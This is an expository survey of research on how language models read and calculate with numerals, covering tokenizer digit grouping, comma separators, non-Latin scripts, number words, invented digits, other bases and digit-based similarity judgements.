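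When digits are grouped from the left, the tokens of the two seven-digit numbers line up with each other but not with the answer's tokens, because the answer has eight digits. The first tokens, 123 and 987, represent ten-thousands, and with a carry they add up to 1111. The answer's first token can hold only three of those four digits, so the last 1 moves into the second token, along with the first two digits left in the middle tokens' sum after the carry. The third of those remaining digits moves into the final token. If the answer also had seven digits, all the tokens would line up.

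### Commas and errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Singh and Strouse tested how digit grouping affects OpenAI's models from 2023. Their main test had 90 additions of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by up to eight solved examples. OpenAI's service accepted only text, so they used commas to control the token boundaries. No token in these models contains both a comma and a digit, so 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens.

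With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the figures were 84.4% and 98.9%.

Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas in the same places, which suggests that commas didn't help just because they are common in ordinary writing. Singh and Strouse also tested whether commas helped by adding tokens, which give the model more steps of computation. They put separators at the left-grouped boundaries, or added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change raised accuracy to the right-grouped level, and the separators often lowered it.

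They then gave GPT-3.5 1,300 sums in which they controlled the length of the answer. With digits grouped from the left, the model got 93.8% of 900 sums right when the answer was as long as at least one of the numbers being added, but 8.25% right when the answer was longer than both. Nearly all of the wrong answers in the second group had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, which put them within 1% of the true sum. In the worked example, the fourth digit is the 1 that moves into the next token.

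The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference to accuracy. Nearly all the other errors, in both groupings, were off by one in the last digit of a token. A missed or unnecessary carry from the next token would cause this error. Singh and Strouse take this regularity as a sign that GPT-3.5 followed some procedure rather than loosely matching each sum to similar ones in its training data. If so, the procedure worked on three-digit tokens and not simply on quantities.

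The model could also convert between groupings. When the examples showed it how to repeat a left-grouped problem with commas before answering, its accuracy rose almost to its level on right-grouped problems. Using commas only in the answer helped much less.

The effect persisted in later versions of GPT-3.5. It was much weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model.

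### Other models and other tokenizers

With an open model, researchers can change the token boundaries without adding commas. Llama 3 8B normally groups digits from the left. When Hugging Face made it group them from the right, without retraining, its average addition accuracy rose from 69.9% to 79.1%. Its accuracy in subtraction, multiplication and division did not change significantly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also reports that Llama 3.1 8B adds and subtracts ten-digit numbers more accurately when digits are grouped from the right.

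Alignment doesn't explain all of Hugging Face's results. When two three-digit numbers have a four-digit sum, left-to-right grouping misaligns the answer's digit groups with those of the numbers being added, yet Llama 3 did slightly better with it. The same was true for six-digit numbers and other numbers whose length is a multiple of three. The model may have benefited from using the same grouping as in training.

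*The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some newer models did as well with correctly placed commas as with plain digits, or better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did consistently worse when numbers contained separators. It uses single-digit tokens, so commas can't improve how its digits are grouped, but the paper concludes that tokenization does not fully explain the drop.

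These tests change how a finished model receives numerals. Singh and Strouse wanted to see a different experiment, in which researchers train the same model on the same data with different tokenizers. Hugging Face did this with models of about 1.45 billion parameters, adjusting the number of layers to keep the total size similar. The table shows their average accuracy in arithmetic:

| Digits | Irregular pieces | Threes from the left | Threes from the right | Single digits |
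|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

One-digit tokens had a clear advantage for numbers with three or more digits. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reported a similar result for models with 0.9 billion parameters, which were better at adding integers, adding decimals and multiplying integers with one-digit tokens than with two- or three-digit tokens. The models with one-digit tokens were also better on problems outside the range of the training data.

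The three-digit row is the best evidence on whether models struggle to combine tokens into a quantity. A model with three-digit tokens receives 580 as a single token, so it has nothing to combine, but it still did much worse than the model that received 5, 8 and 0. One possible reason is that it has to learn roughly a thousand separate tokens, most of them rarer than any single digit. Similarly, in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model that received most six-digit numbers as single tokens failed to learn the repeating number patterns that a model with three-digit tokens learned.

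### When a task needs the characters inside a token

A model may know which quantity a token stands for without having easy access to its digits. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem by testing models, mostly GPT-4o mini, on counting, sorting and reversing tasks that involved letters, words and digits. They compared plain strings, in which the tokenizer merges neighbouring characters, with lists that put each item in its own token.

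When GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, it counted the letter a in strings of 10 to 20 letters with 45.7% accuracy for plain strings and 96.8% for the clearest list format. For strings of 30 to 40 letters, the same change of format raised accuracy from 2.0% to 56.1%. Without step-by-step reasoning, it raised accuracy on the longer strings only from 6.4% to 7.9%. The model needed both separate items and room to write out a running count.

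Sorting digits showed a similar gap. With 5 to 10 digits, accuracy was 56.2% for strings and 84.4% for lists. With 10 to 15 digits, it was 7.9% for strings and 33.0% for lists.

None of these tasks depends on the quantity that a long numeral stands for. To sort the digits of 580, a model has to treat 5, 8 and 0 as three separate items. Zhang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that tokens can hide their parts, but little evidence about whether a model can add 580 and 20. Their lists also contain punctuation that marks where each item begins and ends, which may itself help the model.

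### Giving each number a single token

Kreitner and colleagues gave eight leading models from 2025 500 problems per task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools such as calculators. The models were nearly perfect at sorting short lists and finding the largest or smallest number, but exact calculation usually required long reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 76.6% of additions and 14.2% of multiplications right, using about 21 tokens per problem. With maximum reasoning, it got 98.4% and 97.8% right, averaging 3,779 tokens per addition and 8,749 per multiplication.

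Gemini 2.5 Pro, which splits numerals into single digits, got only 42.2% of multiplications right at its maximum setting. This doesn't show that single-digit tokens are worse, because the two models differ in many other ways. Conversely, differences in tokenization can distort comparisons of ability, which researchers often overlook. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numerals. Another 83 compared models that split them differently without pointing this out.

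Kreitner and colleagues' own proposal is to give every number one token, with a vector calculated from the number itself. They compared three such encodings:

- **xVal** multiplies one learned vector by the number, so the vector's length represents size. Transformers rescale their vectors during processing, which limits the range and precision of this method.
- **FoNE** represents a number as positions on several circles, one for each power of ten. On a circle that repeats every 1,000, 580 is 0.58 of a turn and 20 is 0.02, so adding the turns gives 0.60, the position of 600. No carrying is necessary. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and Kreitner and colleagues argue that a model would have to recover the digits first.
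- **BitTokens**, their own method, uses the 64 binary digits with which computers commonly store decimals. These record a sign, a power of two and a multiplier, so 580 becomes 1.1328125 × 2⁹. The vector also includes the binary digits of 1 divided by the number, to help with division.

They trained small models of 117 million parameters with each encoding and with ordinary tokens. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right:

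| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| Single digits | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

xVal is the closest of these to a pure code for size, and it almost never gave an exact answer. BitTokens give each quantity one code, but that code is itself a notation, in base two. When Kreitner and colleagues replaced base two with base ten, the model's score for multiplication fell from 0.99 to 0.53 on a scale that roughly measures the share of leading digits that are correct. A model can therefore receive each number as one token and still depend heavily on the base of its internal code.

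BitTokens also leave most of the problem of notation unsolved. Software converts numerals into codes before the model processes the text, but it handles only numbers written in digits and doesn't recognise 5.8 × 10² as one number. The model never has to learn that "five hundred and eighty" and 580 should have the same code.

The results also depended on Kreitner and colleagues introducing harder problems gradually during training. Without this step, BitTokens scored lower than single-digit tokens in multiplication. BitTokens also did much worse than ordinary tokens at calculating averages, even when the researchers trained a separate model for that task. This is probably because a one-token answer gets only a single pass through the model.

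*Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tested controlled grouping of digits, special number encodings and models that work on bytes instead of tokens. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than standard byte-pair encoding. BitTokens' success in small models therefore does not yet justify expecting the same in large ones.

### Does the harm come from reading or calculating?

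If splitting a numeral into different tokens changes a model's accuracy, then its performance depends on surface form, but this doesn't show which step fails. As with number words, the model may assemble the wrong quantity, or it may assemble the right one and then make a mistake in the addition or in writing the answer.

The errors Singh and Strouse found suggest that the trouble arises after the model has read the numbers. Two seven-digit numbers are split in the same way whether their sum has seven digits or eight, so they should be about equally hard to read. Yet grouping digits from the left reduced accuracy only slightly when the answer was no longer than the numbers being added, and severely when it was longer. This resembles the interaction between notation and difficulty that psychologists looked for in people. When the digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 got at most 25 of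 the same 400 longer-answer sums wrong, so the sums themselves were not too hard for it.

GPT-3.5 could also keep track of each token's place value. When digits are grouped in threes from the left, the tokens of a seven-digit number and a nine-digit number don't line up. A first token of 123 counts ten-thousands in the seven-digit number and millions in the nine-digit one. The 900 sums with few errors included 600 that added numbers of unequal length.

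Baeumel and colleagues separated the two sides of the problem directly. They trained very small models to add numbers up to 999, and varied the tokens in the question and the answer independently. They also wrote digits in reverse order, so that a model calculates the ones first and never needs a carry from a digit it has yet to write. The table shows the average accuracy of the five best versions of each model:

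| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | One token | 98.9% |
| One token per number | Single digits | 98.6% |
| One token per number | One token | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that how the answer is split into tokens matters most, because models that split answers the same way learned at similar rates under the same training settings. How the question is split seems to matter too. Among the best versions of the models that answered in one token, those that received the question split into single digits were almost 14 percentage points more accurate.

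The researchers also trained probes on the hidden states at the equals sign. In models that answered digit by digit, linear probes recovered the ones digit of the sum but were close to chance for the tens and hundreds. In models that answered in one token, information about all three digits was available by the last layer. A model that writes one digit at a time may therefore never have the whole sum in readable form before it starts to answer. When the models wrote the digits in the normal order, hundreds digit first, the later digits became partly readable, since the first digit can depend on a carry from them.

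Singh and Strouse's repetition experiment leaves open whether GPT-3.5 had trouble reading the numerals or calculating with them. Answering in the better grouping wasn't enough, and the model needed the question in that grouping too, which suggests a reading problem. But when the question is grouped from the left and the answer from the right, their token boundaries usually don't line up, so the poor results could equally come from the calculation.

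A clearer test would use an open model such as Llama 3 and left-grouped sums that it gets wrong. Researchers could train probes to recover the exact numbers in the prompt from the hidden states after each numeral. If the probes recover 1,235,567 where the prompt has 1,234,567, and the model's answer is 1,000 too high, the model would have assembled the wrong quantity and then added correctly. If the probes recover the right numbers as often in failed sums as in successful ones, the grouping causes errors at a later step.

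Activation patching could test the first explanation. Seven-digit numbers have three tokens in either grouping, so researchers could copy the hidden state at a numeral's last token from a right-grouped run into a left-grouped one. If this alone corrected the answer, the model would be using information assembled at that position. If it made no difference, the model might already have assembled the quantity correctly, or it might be adding the tokens group by group without using the whole quantity.

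## How much does accuracy change when only the notation changes?

Replacing digits with other symbols or with words is a harder test than moving token boundaries, which leaves the digits unchanged. A model that calculates with quantities would only have to read the new numerals and write its answer in the same notation. Many models from 2025 and earlier lost most of their accuracy on such tests, especially when they had to answer immediately. Some did far better when they had a key to the symbols and could write out their steps.

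### Arithmetic in twenty other scripts

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in ordinary Hindu-Arabic digits and in 20 other scripts. The problems covered all four basic operations on whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits. In nearly all the scripts, each digit has a direct counterpart, so 580 becomes ๕๘๐ in Thai.

The researchers first checked whether the models could read the numerals by asking them to translate 30 numbers from each script into ordinary digits. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% right, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama 3.3 70B 77%. Most of the errors came from a few scripts. All four models translated every number correctly in ten scripts, including Devanagari (used for Hindi), Thai and Tamil. But Claude got only 7% right in Osmanya, a rare script for Somali. Five smaller models did much worse, so the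 researchers focused on the large ones.

Average accuracy on the arithmetic problems was about 66 to 87% lower in the other scripts than in ordinary digits, depending on the model, with Gemini doing worst.

Reddy and colleagues then used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a problem changes the log-odds of a right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They left out Gemini and five scripts because there were too few right answers to analyse. The table shows ten of the remaining scripts. Its second column gives each script's share of the digits in samples from four public collections of training text. The last column applies each script's coefficient to a problem that a model gets right 90% of the time in ordinary digits.

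| Script | Share of digits | Coefficient | Accuracy instead of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2% | −1.29 | 71% |
| Devanagari | 9.1% | −2.00 | 55% |
| Bengali | 1.4% | −2.19 | 50% |
| Khmer | 0.7% | −2.01 | 55% |
| Thai | 0.4% | −2.23 | 49% |
| Malayalam | 0.4% | −3.12 | 28% |
| Chinese | 0.3% | −3.54 | 21% |
| Kannada | 0.2% | −2.02 | 54% |
| Tamil | 0.1% | −3.41 | 23% |
| Lao | 0.002% | −2.75 | 37% |

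Tokenizers often split rare digits into several tokens, but this explains little of the loss in accuracy. In the regression, which includes tokens per digit as a separate feature, one extra token per digit would lower accuracy from 90% to only about 88%.

Accuracy falls most with Chinese numerals, but switching to them is also a different kind of change, because the Chinese problems wrote numbers the way number words do, with characters for ten, hundred, thousand and ten thousand. For example, 3,826,995 became the equivalent of "three hundred eighty-two ten-thousands, six thousand nine hundred ninety-five". Some models had trouble even reading these numerals, and Llama translated only 20% of them correctly.

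### Reading, calculating or writing the answer

Tamil is a better test of what causes the errors, because the models translated all 30 Tamil numbers correctly but still did badly at Tamil arithmetic. If they always converted numerals into an abstract code and calculated with that, problems in a script they could read this well should have been nearly as easy as problems in ordinary digits.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, translating ๕๘๐ into 580 requires no grasp of the quantity, because a model can replace the symbols one at a time, much like the direct route between notations in Dehaene's model of human number processing. High translation scores therefore show that the models recognised the digits, but not that they had an abstract code for the number.

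The arithmetic task required the models to write in the other script as well as read it. The prompt told them to answer in the script of the question, and only an exact match counted. For ๕๘๐ plus ๒๐, the answer 600 was marked wrong because the expected answer was ๖๐๐. The translation test covered only conversion from other scripts into ordinary digits. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from writing the answer, a step McCloskey would have assigned to the production system.

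The prompt also told the models to give only the answer, and Reddy and colleagues deliberately did not test step-by-step reasoning. A model that reasons step by step could convert both numbers to ordinary digits, add them and convert the result back. In this experiment, the models didn't reliably do the equivalent without writing out the steps.

Naming the script in the prompt made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Accuracy improved when the researchers translated the word for the operation, such as "plus", into a language that uses the script, and when they wrote the whole prompt in that language. It improved most when they also added a key showing which ordinary digit each symbol stands for.

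That the key helped suggests that the models calculate through familiar digits. But a key works in both directions, so it may also have helped them write the answer. Translating "plus" helped too, but this is even harder to attribute to calculation because the numerals stayed the same. An English prompt may instead have made the models more likely to answer in ordinary digits.

Reddy and colleagues write that better prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but the average improvement in their regression is more modest. In the Devanagari example, writing the whole prompt in Hindi would raise accuracy from 55% to about 61%, and adding the key would raise it to 69%, still well below 90%.

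### The same digits with other separators

Countries also differ in how they punctuate ordinary digits. Reddy and colleagues compared six conventions in the same tests where Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with separators. The table again starts from a problem that a model gets right 90% of the time in the usual American and British convention.

| Convention | Coefficient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 0 | 90% |
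| 922 436.38 | −0.99 | 77% |
| 922'436,38 | −1.28 | 71% |
| 9,22,436.38 | −1.34 | 70% |
| 922 436,38 | −1.46 | 68% |
| 922.436,38 | −2.26 | 48% |

The convention in the last row is common in Europe and Latin America. Reddy and colleagues point out that in training text, groups of digits separated by full stops are often IP addresses, which don't appear in sums. Another likely cause is ambiguity, because 4.359 means 4,359 in this convention but a little over 4 in an English text. If a model reads it as the smaller number and then adds correctly, it has made a reading error, but the researchers' error analysis would class the mistake as an arithmetic error.

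These tests, unlike those with other scripts, varied whether the answer had to match the question's notation. When it did, the log-odds of a correct answer fell by 0.79, which would lower accuracy from 90% to 80%. Naming the separators in the prompt recovered nearly all of this loss. Two worked examples helped even more, and would raise the 48% in the last row to 84%. The models could evidently do most of these calculations once the prompt made clear how to read the numbers and write the answer. Having to match the notation may lower accuracy more for scripts that models rarely write.

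### Number words

"Five hundred and eighty" differs from 580 in structure as well as in symbols, because it names the hundreds, which the digits show only by position. De Varda and colleagues tested models on 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, such as 44 + 22, using number words in English, Spanish and Italian, with one worked example in the same notation. Median accuracy was 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. No model did better in Spanish than in English, or in Italian than in Spanish.

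The numbers had only two or three digits, and the models could solve most of the problems when the numbers were written in digits. However, these were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Assistants that reason before they answer could do much better.

Here too, part of the difficulty may lie in writing the answer. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), a paper on small models that solve problems step by step, reports that replacing the numbers in the written reasoning with English words lowered accuracy by only 2.4%. Most of the errors occurred in problems where the final answer was also in words.

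Models sometimes handle number words better than digits. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. Most did slightly better with number words than with digits for whole numbers of up to four digits, though accuracy was low with both. The paper suggests that words may preserve more information because the models' vocabularies usually contain them whole.

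### Invented digits

Models may have seen plenty of Thai or Italian numbers in training. To rule this out, *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the digits 0 to 9 with arbitrary letters. In one version, u stood for 0, d for 1 and a for 2, so 1 + 1 = 2 became d + d = a. The prompt gave the sum of every pair of letters, instructions for carrying and two worked examples, but not the digit each letter replaced.

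Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% with ordinary digits to 7.5% with letters, and GPT-4o's fell from 93.4% to 9.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's, with its reasoning mode on, fell from 99.2% to 56.0%. Some of the numbers had 20 digits, and a single mistake in using the table made the whole answer wrong. But the models had just as many opportunities to make a mistake with ordinary digits, and the best of them rarely did.

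De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) made the task easier in *Semantic Deception* by telling the models which digit each new symbol stood for, allowing them to reason, and accepting answers in either notation. The test used five additions of numbers with three to five digits, and each model attempted each sum ten times. When the symbols were meaningless strings of letters, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek V3 got every sum right, DeepSeek R1 scored 96%, and GPT-4o scored 94%.

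GPT-4o scored 9.6% in one study and 94% in the other. The key probably explains part of the difference, because it let the model translate each problem into a familiar sum. But the study with the key also used shorter numbers and didn't require the model to answer in the new symbols.

De Leeuw and colleagues' main experiment replaced digits and arithmetic signs with symbols that already had a meaning. For example, "capital" stood for 2, "what" for 3 and "France" for the plus sign, so the sum 34825 + 6071 = became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". On these questions, o1 got 94% of the sums right and V3 got 88%, but GPT-4o and R1 each got only 40%.

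R1 sometimes answered the question instead of adding the numbers. GPT-4o always attempted the addition but usually got it wrong. Once a model has converted the words into quantities, whether they also form a question should not affect the addition. GPT-4o's answers alone don't show whether it made mistakes in the conversion or the meanings of the words affected later steps.

### Other bases

Base 7 uses familiar digits but different place values, so 66 means 6 × 7 + 6, or 48. A model that calculated with quantities would have to read the numerals differently and convert its answer to base 7, but the calculation in between would be the same as if the number had been written as 48 in base 10.

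*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes sample responses to the problem 66 + 50 in base 7. One response converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base ten, added them to get 83, and converted this back to 146, the right answer. Another added the digits column by column, but worked out 6 + 5 as 11 in base ten before dividing by 7. A third gave 116, the base-ten answer.

Both successful methods relied on base-ten facts, as most people's would. This is compatible with an abstract code like McCloskey's, which is also organised in powers of ten. The wrong answer looks more like the result of calculating with the numerals without regard to what they stand for.

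Models can do poorly in bases other than ten even when they can reason before answering. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem, using numbers of one to ten digits. Every model solved every base-ten addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts.

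Long multiplication in base 7 takes many steps, and each attempt was limited to 10,240 tokens, so some may have run out of tokens before finishing. On shorter problems, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters could calculate in base 7, but not reliably. It got 8% of three-digit additions right on the first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts.

### Are rare notations merely unfamiliar?

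Poor results in a rare notation don't by themselves show that a model lacks an abstract code. People are slower with number words than with digits, and bilinguals can be better at arithmetic in the language they learned it in. Someone who had just learned the Thai digits would be slow and make mistakes even if they calculated with quantities. Models may have the same problem with notations they have rarely seen.

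Some of Reddy and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Perso-Arabic and Devanagari are the most common of the 20 scripts in training text, and they have the smallest penalties. But Kannada digits have almost the same penalty as Devanagari digits, though they are much rarer, and Malayalam digits have a far larger penalty than Kannada digits, though they are twice as common.

Yan and colleagues found that extra training on sums in invented digits also helped Qwen2.5-7B. Its accuracy on such sums rose from 0.6% to 30.7%, and for numbers of one to three digits it reached 97%. However, its accuracy in ordinary digits fell from 83% to zero. When trained on ordinary digits instead, the model scored 97% in ordinary digits and zero in invented ones.

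If the model used the same calculation for both notations, practice with one should have helped with the other. But the zeros could also mean that the model had learned to write every answer in the notation it was trained on. A different training method, which used pairs of right and wrong answers, reduced accuracy less. After training on invented digits, the model scored 24.1% with them and 50.7% with ordinary digits, down from 83% before training, so there was still no sign that practice with one notation helped with the other.

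Yan and colleagues also kept ordinary digits but changed their values, for example by swapping 0 and 1. With numbers of up to three digits, Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3% of these sums right, compared with 55.4% for sums written in letters, even though the digits were familiar symbols. What the model had learned about ordinary digits seems to have interfered, as one would expect if it had learned addition facts for those particular symbols.

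A better test of the unfamiliarity explanation would separate exposure to a notation from practice in calculating with it. Researchers could train a model on text with new digits in dates, prices and translations, but no sums, until it could read and write the new digits as accurately as ordinary ones. If the model then added equally well in both notations, the earlier failures would have come from lack of exposure, but if it still added poorly with the new digits, its calculation would depend on the notation.

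Existing data could provide an easier check, based on the psychologists' method of varying notation and difficulty together. If a rare script only makes numerals harder to read, it should reduce accuracy no more on sums with many carries than on sums of the same length with none, after adjusting for their different error rates in ordinary digits. Reddy and colleagues' regression can't test this, because it estimates one penalty for each script and assumes it is the same for every operation and length.

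### Working out a new number system

Number words often contain arithmetic that speakers don't notice. English "twenty-nine" means 20 + 9, while the Bengali word for 29 means 30 − 1, and the expression in Birom, a Nigerian language, means 2 × 12 + 5. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could discover such rules. They gave o1-mini and a small DeepSeek model ten puzzles, each about a different language, adapted from linguistics competitions for school students.

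The researchers replaced the number words with letters or made-up words so the models couldn't recognise them. They presented each puzzle in four ways. The original version left the operation unstated (as in "A B"). The other three marked it with a familiar symbol (as in "A + B"), an unfamiliar symbol, or a made-up word.

With familiar symbols for the operations, o1-mini solved almost every puzzle, but neither model was reliable without them. Unfamiliar symbols helped much less. When the numerals were also made-up words, marking the operation with an unfamiliar word made the puzzles harder on average than leaving it unmarked. The models therefore struggled mainly to recognise that the numerals contained operations, which is a reading problem. Reddy and colleagues' models, by contrast, could read most of the numerals and still failed at the arithmetic.

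Bhattacharya and colleagues also made simple puzzles that differed in one feature, such as the base, the order of the parts, or whether the system used subtraction. GPT-4 and o1-mini solved these in every base from 4 to 19, so an unusual base alone was not enough to make them fail. Working out what a short numeral means in another base is evidently much easier than multiplying long numbers in it.

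The researchers conclude that models can't infer the structure of numerals the way people can, but the evidence for this is limited. The study used only ten puzzles and two models, and the people in the comparison were successful competitors in linguistics contests, who are not typical.

At least one model from 2026 can learn new systems of number words. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six systems with features from real languages. Some put the units before the tens, as German does, and two were based on Igbo, in which 1,000 is "one thousand" but 2,000 is "thousand two". The models saw a few dozen examples, mostly numbers up to 30, and then had to name 500 other numbers below a million.

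Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Reddy and colleagues had also tested, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages. In the two Igbo-like languages, its apparent errors came from a bug in the researchers' program. The special word order was meant for the number one, as Opus had more naturally inferred, but the program applied it to every multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 163 in 163,000.

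These tasks are easier in one respect than the competition puzzles, because the examples include a complete count from 1 to 30. They also test naming, not arithmetic. None of the studies of arithmetic in other scripts, number words or invented digits used Roman numerals. None included a leading model from 2026 either, so the large losses they found may no longer apply to the strongest models. A model that can read and write a new system could translate each problem into ordinary digits, solve it and translate the answer back. It would then be accurate in every notation it could translate, even if it could calculate only in ordinary digits.

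## Do digit strings distort models' judgements of size?

A model that reads ordinary digits correctly may still be influenced by how they look. The numerals 785 and 685 differ in only one digit, but 785 is much closer in size to 791. If a model picks 685 over 791 as the number closer to 785, the written form has affected its judgement of size, even though all three numbers are in the same notation.

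### Two ways to measure distance

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Turning 785 into 685 takes one replacement, and turning 785 into 791 takes two.

For distance in size, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, used a logarithmic formula:

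d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|).

They also added a tiny constant to each number so that the formula works for 0. The distance between two positive numbers is 1 minus the ratio of the smaller to the larger, so 10 and 20 are 0.5 apart, but 500 and 510 are only about 0.02 apart. This fits the finding that people judge size by ratio.

| Compared with 785 | Difference | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance |
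|---|---|---|---|
| 685 | 100 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 791 | 6 | 2 | 0.008 |

Edit distance depends on how numbers are written, but logarithmic distance does not. The numbers 785, 685 and 791 become 30101, 22231 and 30113 in base 4. Turning 785 into 685 now takes four digit changes, while turning it into 791 still takes two, so 791 is closer to 785 by both measures.

### Similarity ratings from six models

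Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to rate the similarity of two numbers from 0 to 1. They covered every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in both orders, which took a million ratings per model. They then used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained.

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation and edit distance alone explained 21%. Together they explained 73%, so edit distance added about 12 percentage points. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the combined figure to 57%.

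The Llama models have a single token for every number from 0 to 999, so the splitting of numerals into several tokens can't explain their results. Marjieh and colleagues chose this range because each number in it is a single token, which they report is true for all six models. Mixtral may be an exception, because its developer, Mistral, has generally used a separate token for each digit. In the other models, 785 and 685 have no token in common, so the influence of the digits must come from what the model has learned about each token.

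The researchers also labelled the numbers with int() or str(), the Python commands that convert a value to a whole number or a string of text. The table shows how much of the variation each distance explained:

| Label | Logarithmic distance | Edit distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

With the int() label, edit distance still added about 8 percentage points to what logarithmic distance explained. With str(), it added about 21.

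Three of the models also rated numbers written in base 4 and base 8, with the base stated in the prompt. If the ratings depended only on quantity, they would have been the same in every base. But in Llama 3.1 70B, the share explained by logarithmic distance fell from 78% in base 10 to 34% in base 4, while the share explained by edit distance rose from 11% to 37%. GPT-4o's ratings shifted in the same direction, but less. Many base-4 numerals have four or five digits, which these models split into several tokens, so tokenization may have contributed to the shift. The models may also have failed to work out the quantities and compared the digits instead.

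Marjieh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict logarithmic distance and edit distance from Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt. The outputs of the probe for logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The probe for edit distance was less accurate, and its outputs correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance.

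Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the model's representation mixes edit distance and numerical distance. However, even perfect probes would show some overlap, because the two distances are related. For example, a one-digit number and a three-digit number are always at least two edits apart and far apart in size.

### Did the models misjudge size or interpret the question differently?

Perhaps the models gave sensible answers to an ambiguous question. Two numbers can be similar in size, in their digits or in other ways, and someone comparing bus routes or phone numbers would look at the digits. Shared digits can also reflect shared arithmetic properties. For example, 785 and 685 both end in 85, so they leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 4, 5 or 10.

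Marjieh and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may cause the mixture, and the effect of the labels supports this. Edit distance still affected the ratings with int(), but that label only marks the numerals as whole numbers and doesn't specify that their sizes should be compared. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people's ratings would depend less on the digits.

Even in people, similarity ratings may not directly measure how the mind represents things. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that people's similarity judgements violate the basic rules of distance. One of those rules is that A is as far from B as B is from A. Marjieh and colleagues averaged the ratings for the two orders, which would hide any violation of this rule.

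Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, repeated the ratings with 12 models and the numbers from 1525 to 2524. When the prompt called them numbers, logarithmic distance was the best single predictor in nine of the models. When the prompt called them years, logarithmic distance explained less of the variation in every model except one, where it had already explained none. In six models, the best predictor became a distance measure that treats years as closer together the further they are from 2025. The digits were the same in both versions, so the ratings depended on how the model interpreted the numerals.

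### Questions about size alone

Marjieh and colleagues also gave the models a problem with only one right answer. For example, a task called for a compound with a concentration of about 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. They created 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers. The wrong option always matched the target except in its first digit, which was one lower. The right option shared only the target's first digit.

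The table shows how often three of the models chose the wrong tube. The other three had error rates between those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Three digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.38% | 19.04% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.86% | 47.03% |

The question is clearly about concentration, so ambiguity doesn't explain these errors. It is less certain that shared digits caused them. Guessing would produce a 50% error rate, so the smaller Llama model may have been unable to do most of the five-digit problems. A better test would include wrong options that are just as far from the target but share none of its digits. If the models made fewer errors on those, the shared digits would be the cause of the extra errors.

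Tokenization may also have made the five-digit problems harder. Llama 3.1 splits the target, 22565, into 225 and 65, and the wrong option, 12565, into 125 and 65. The right option, 28743, shares no token with the target.

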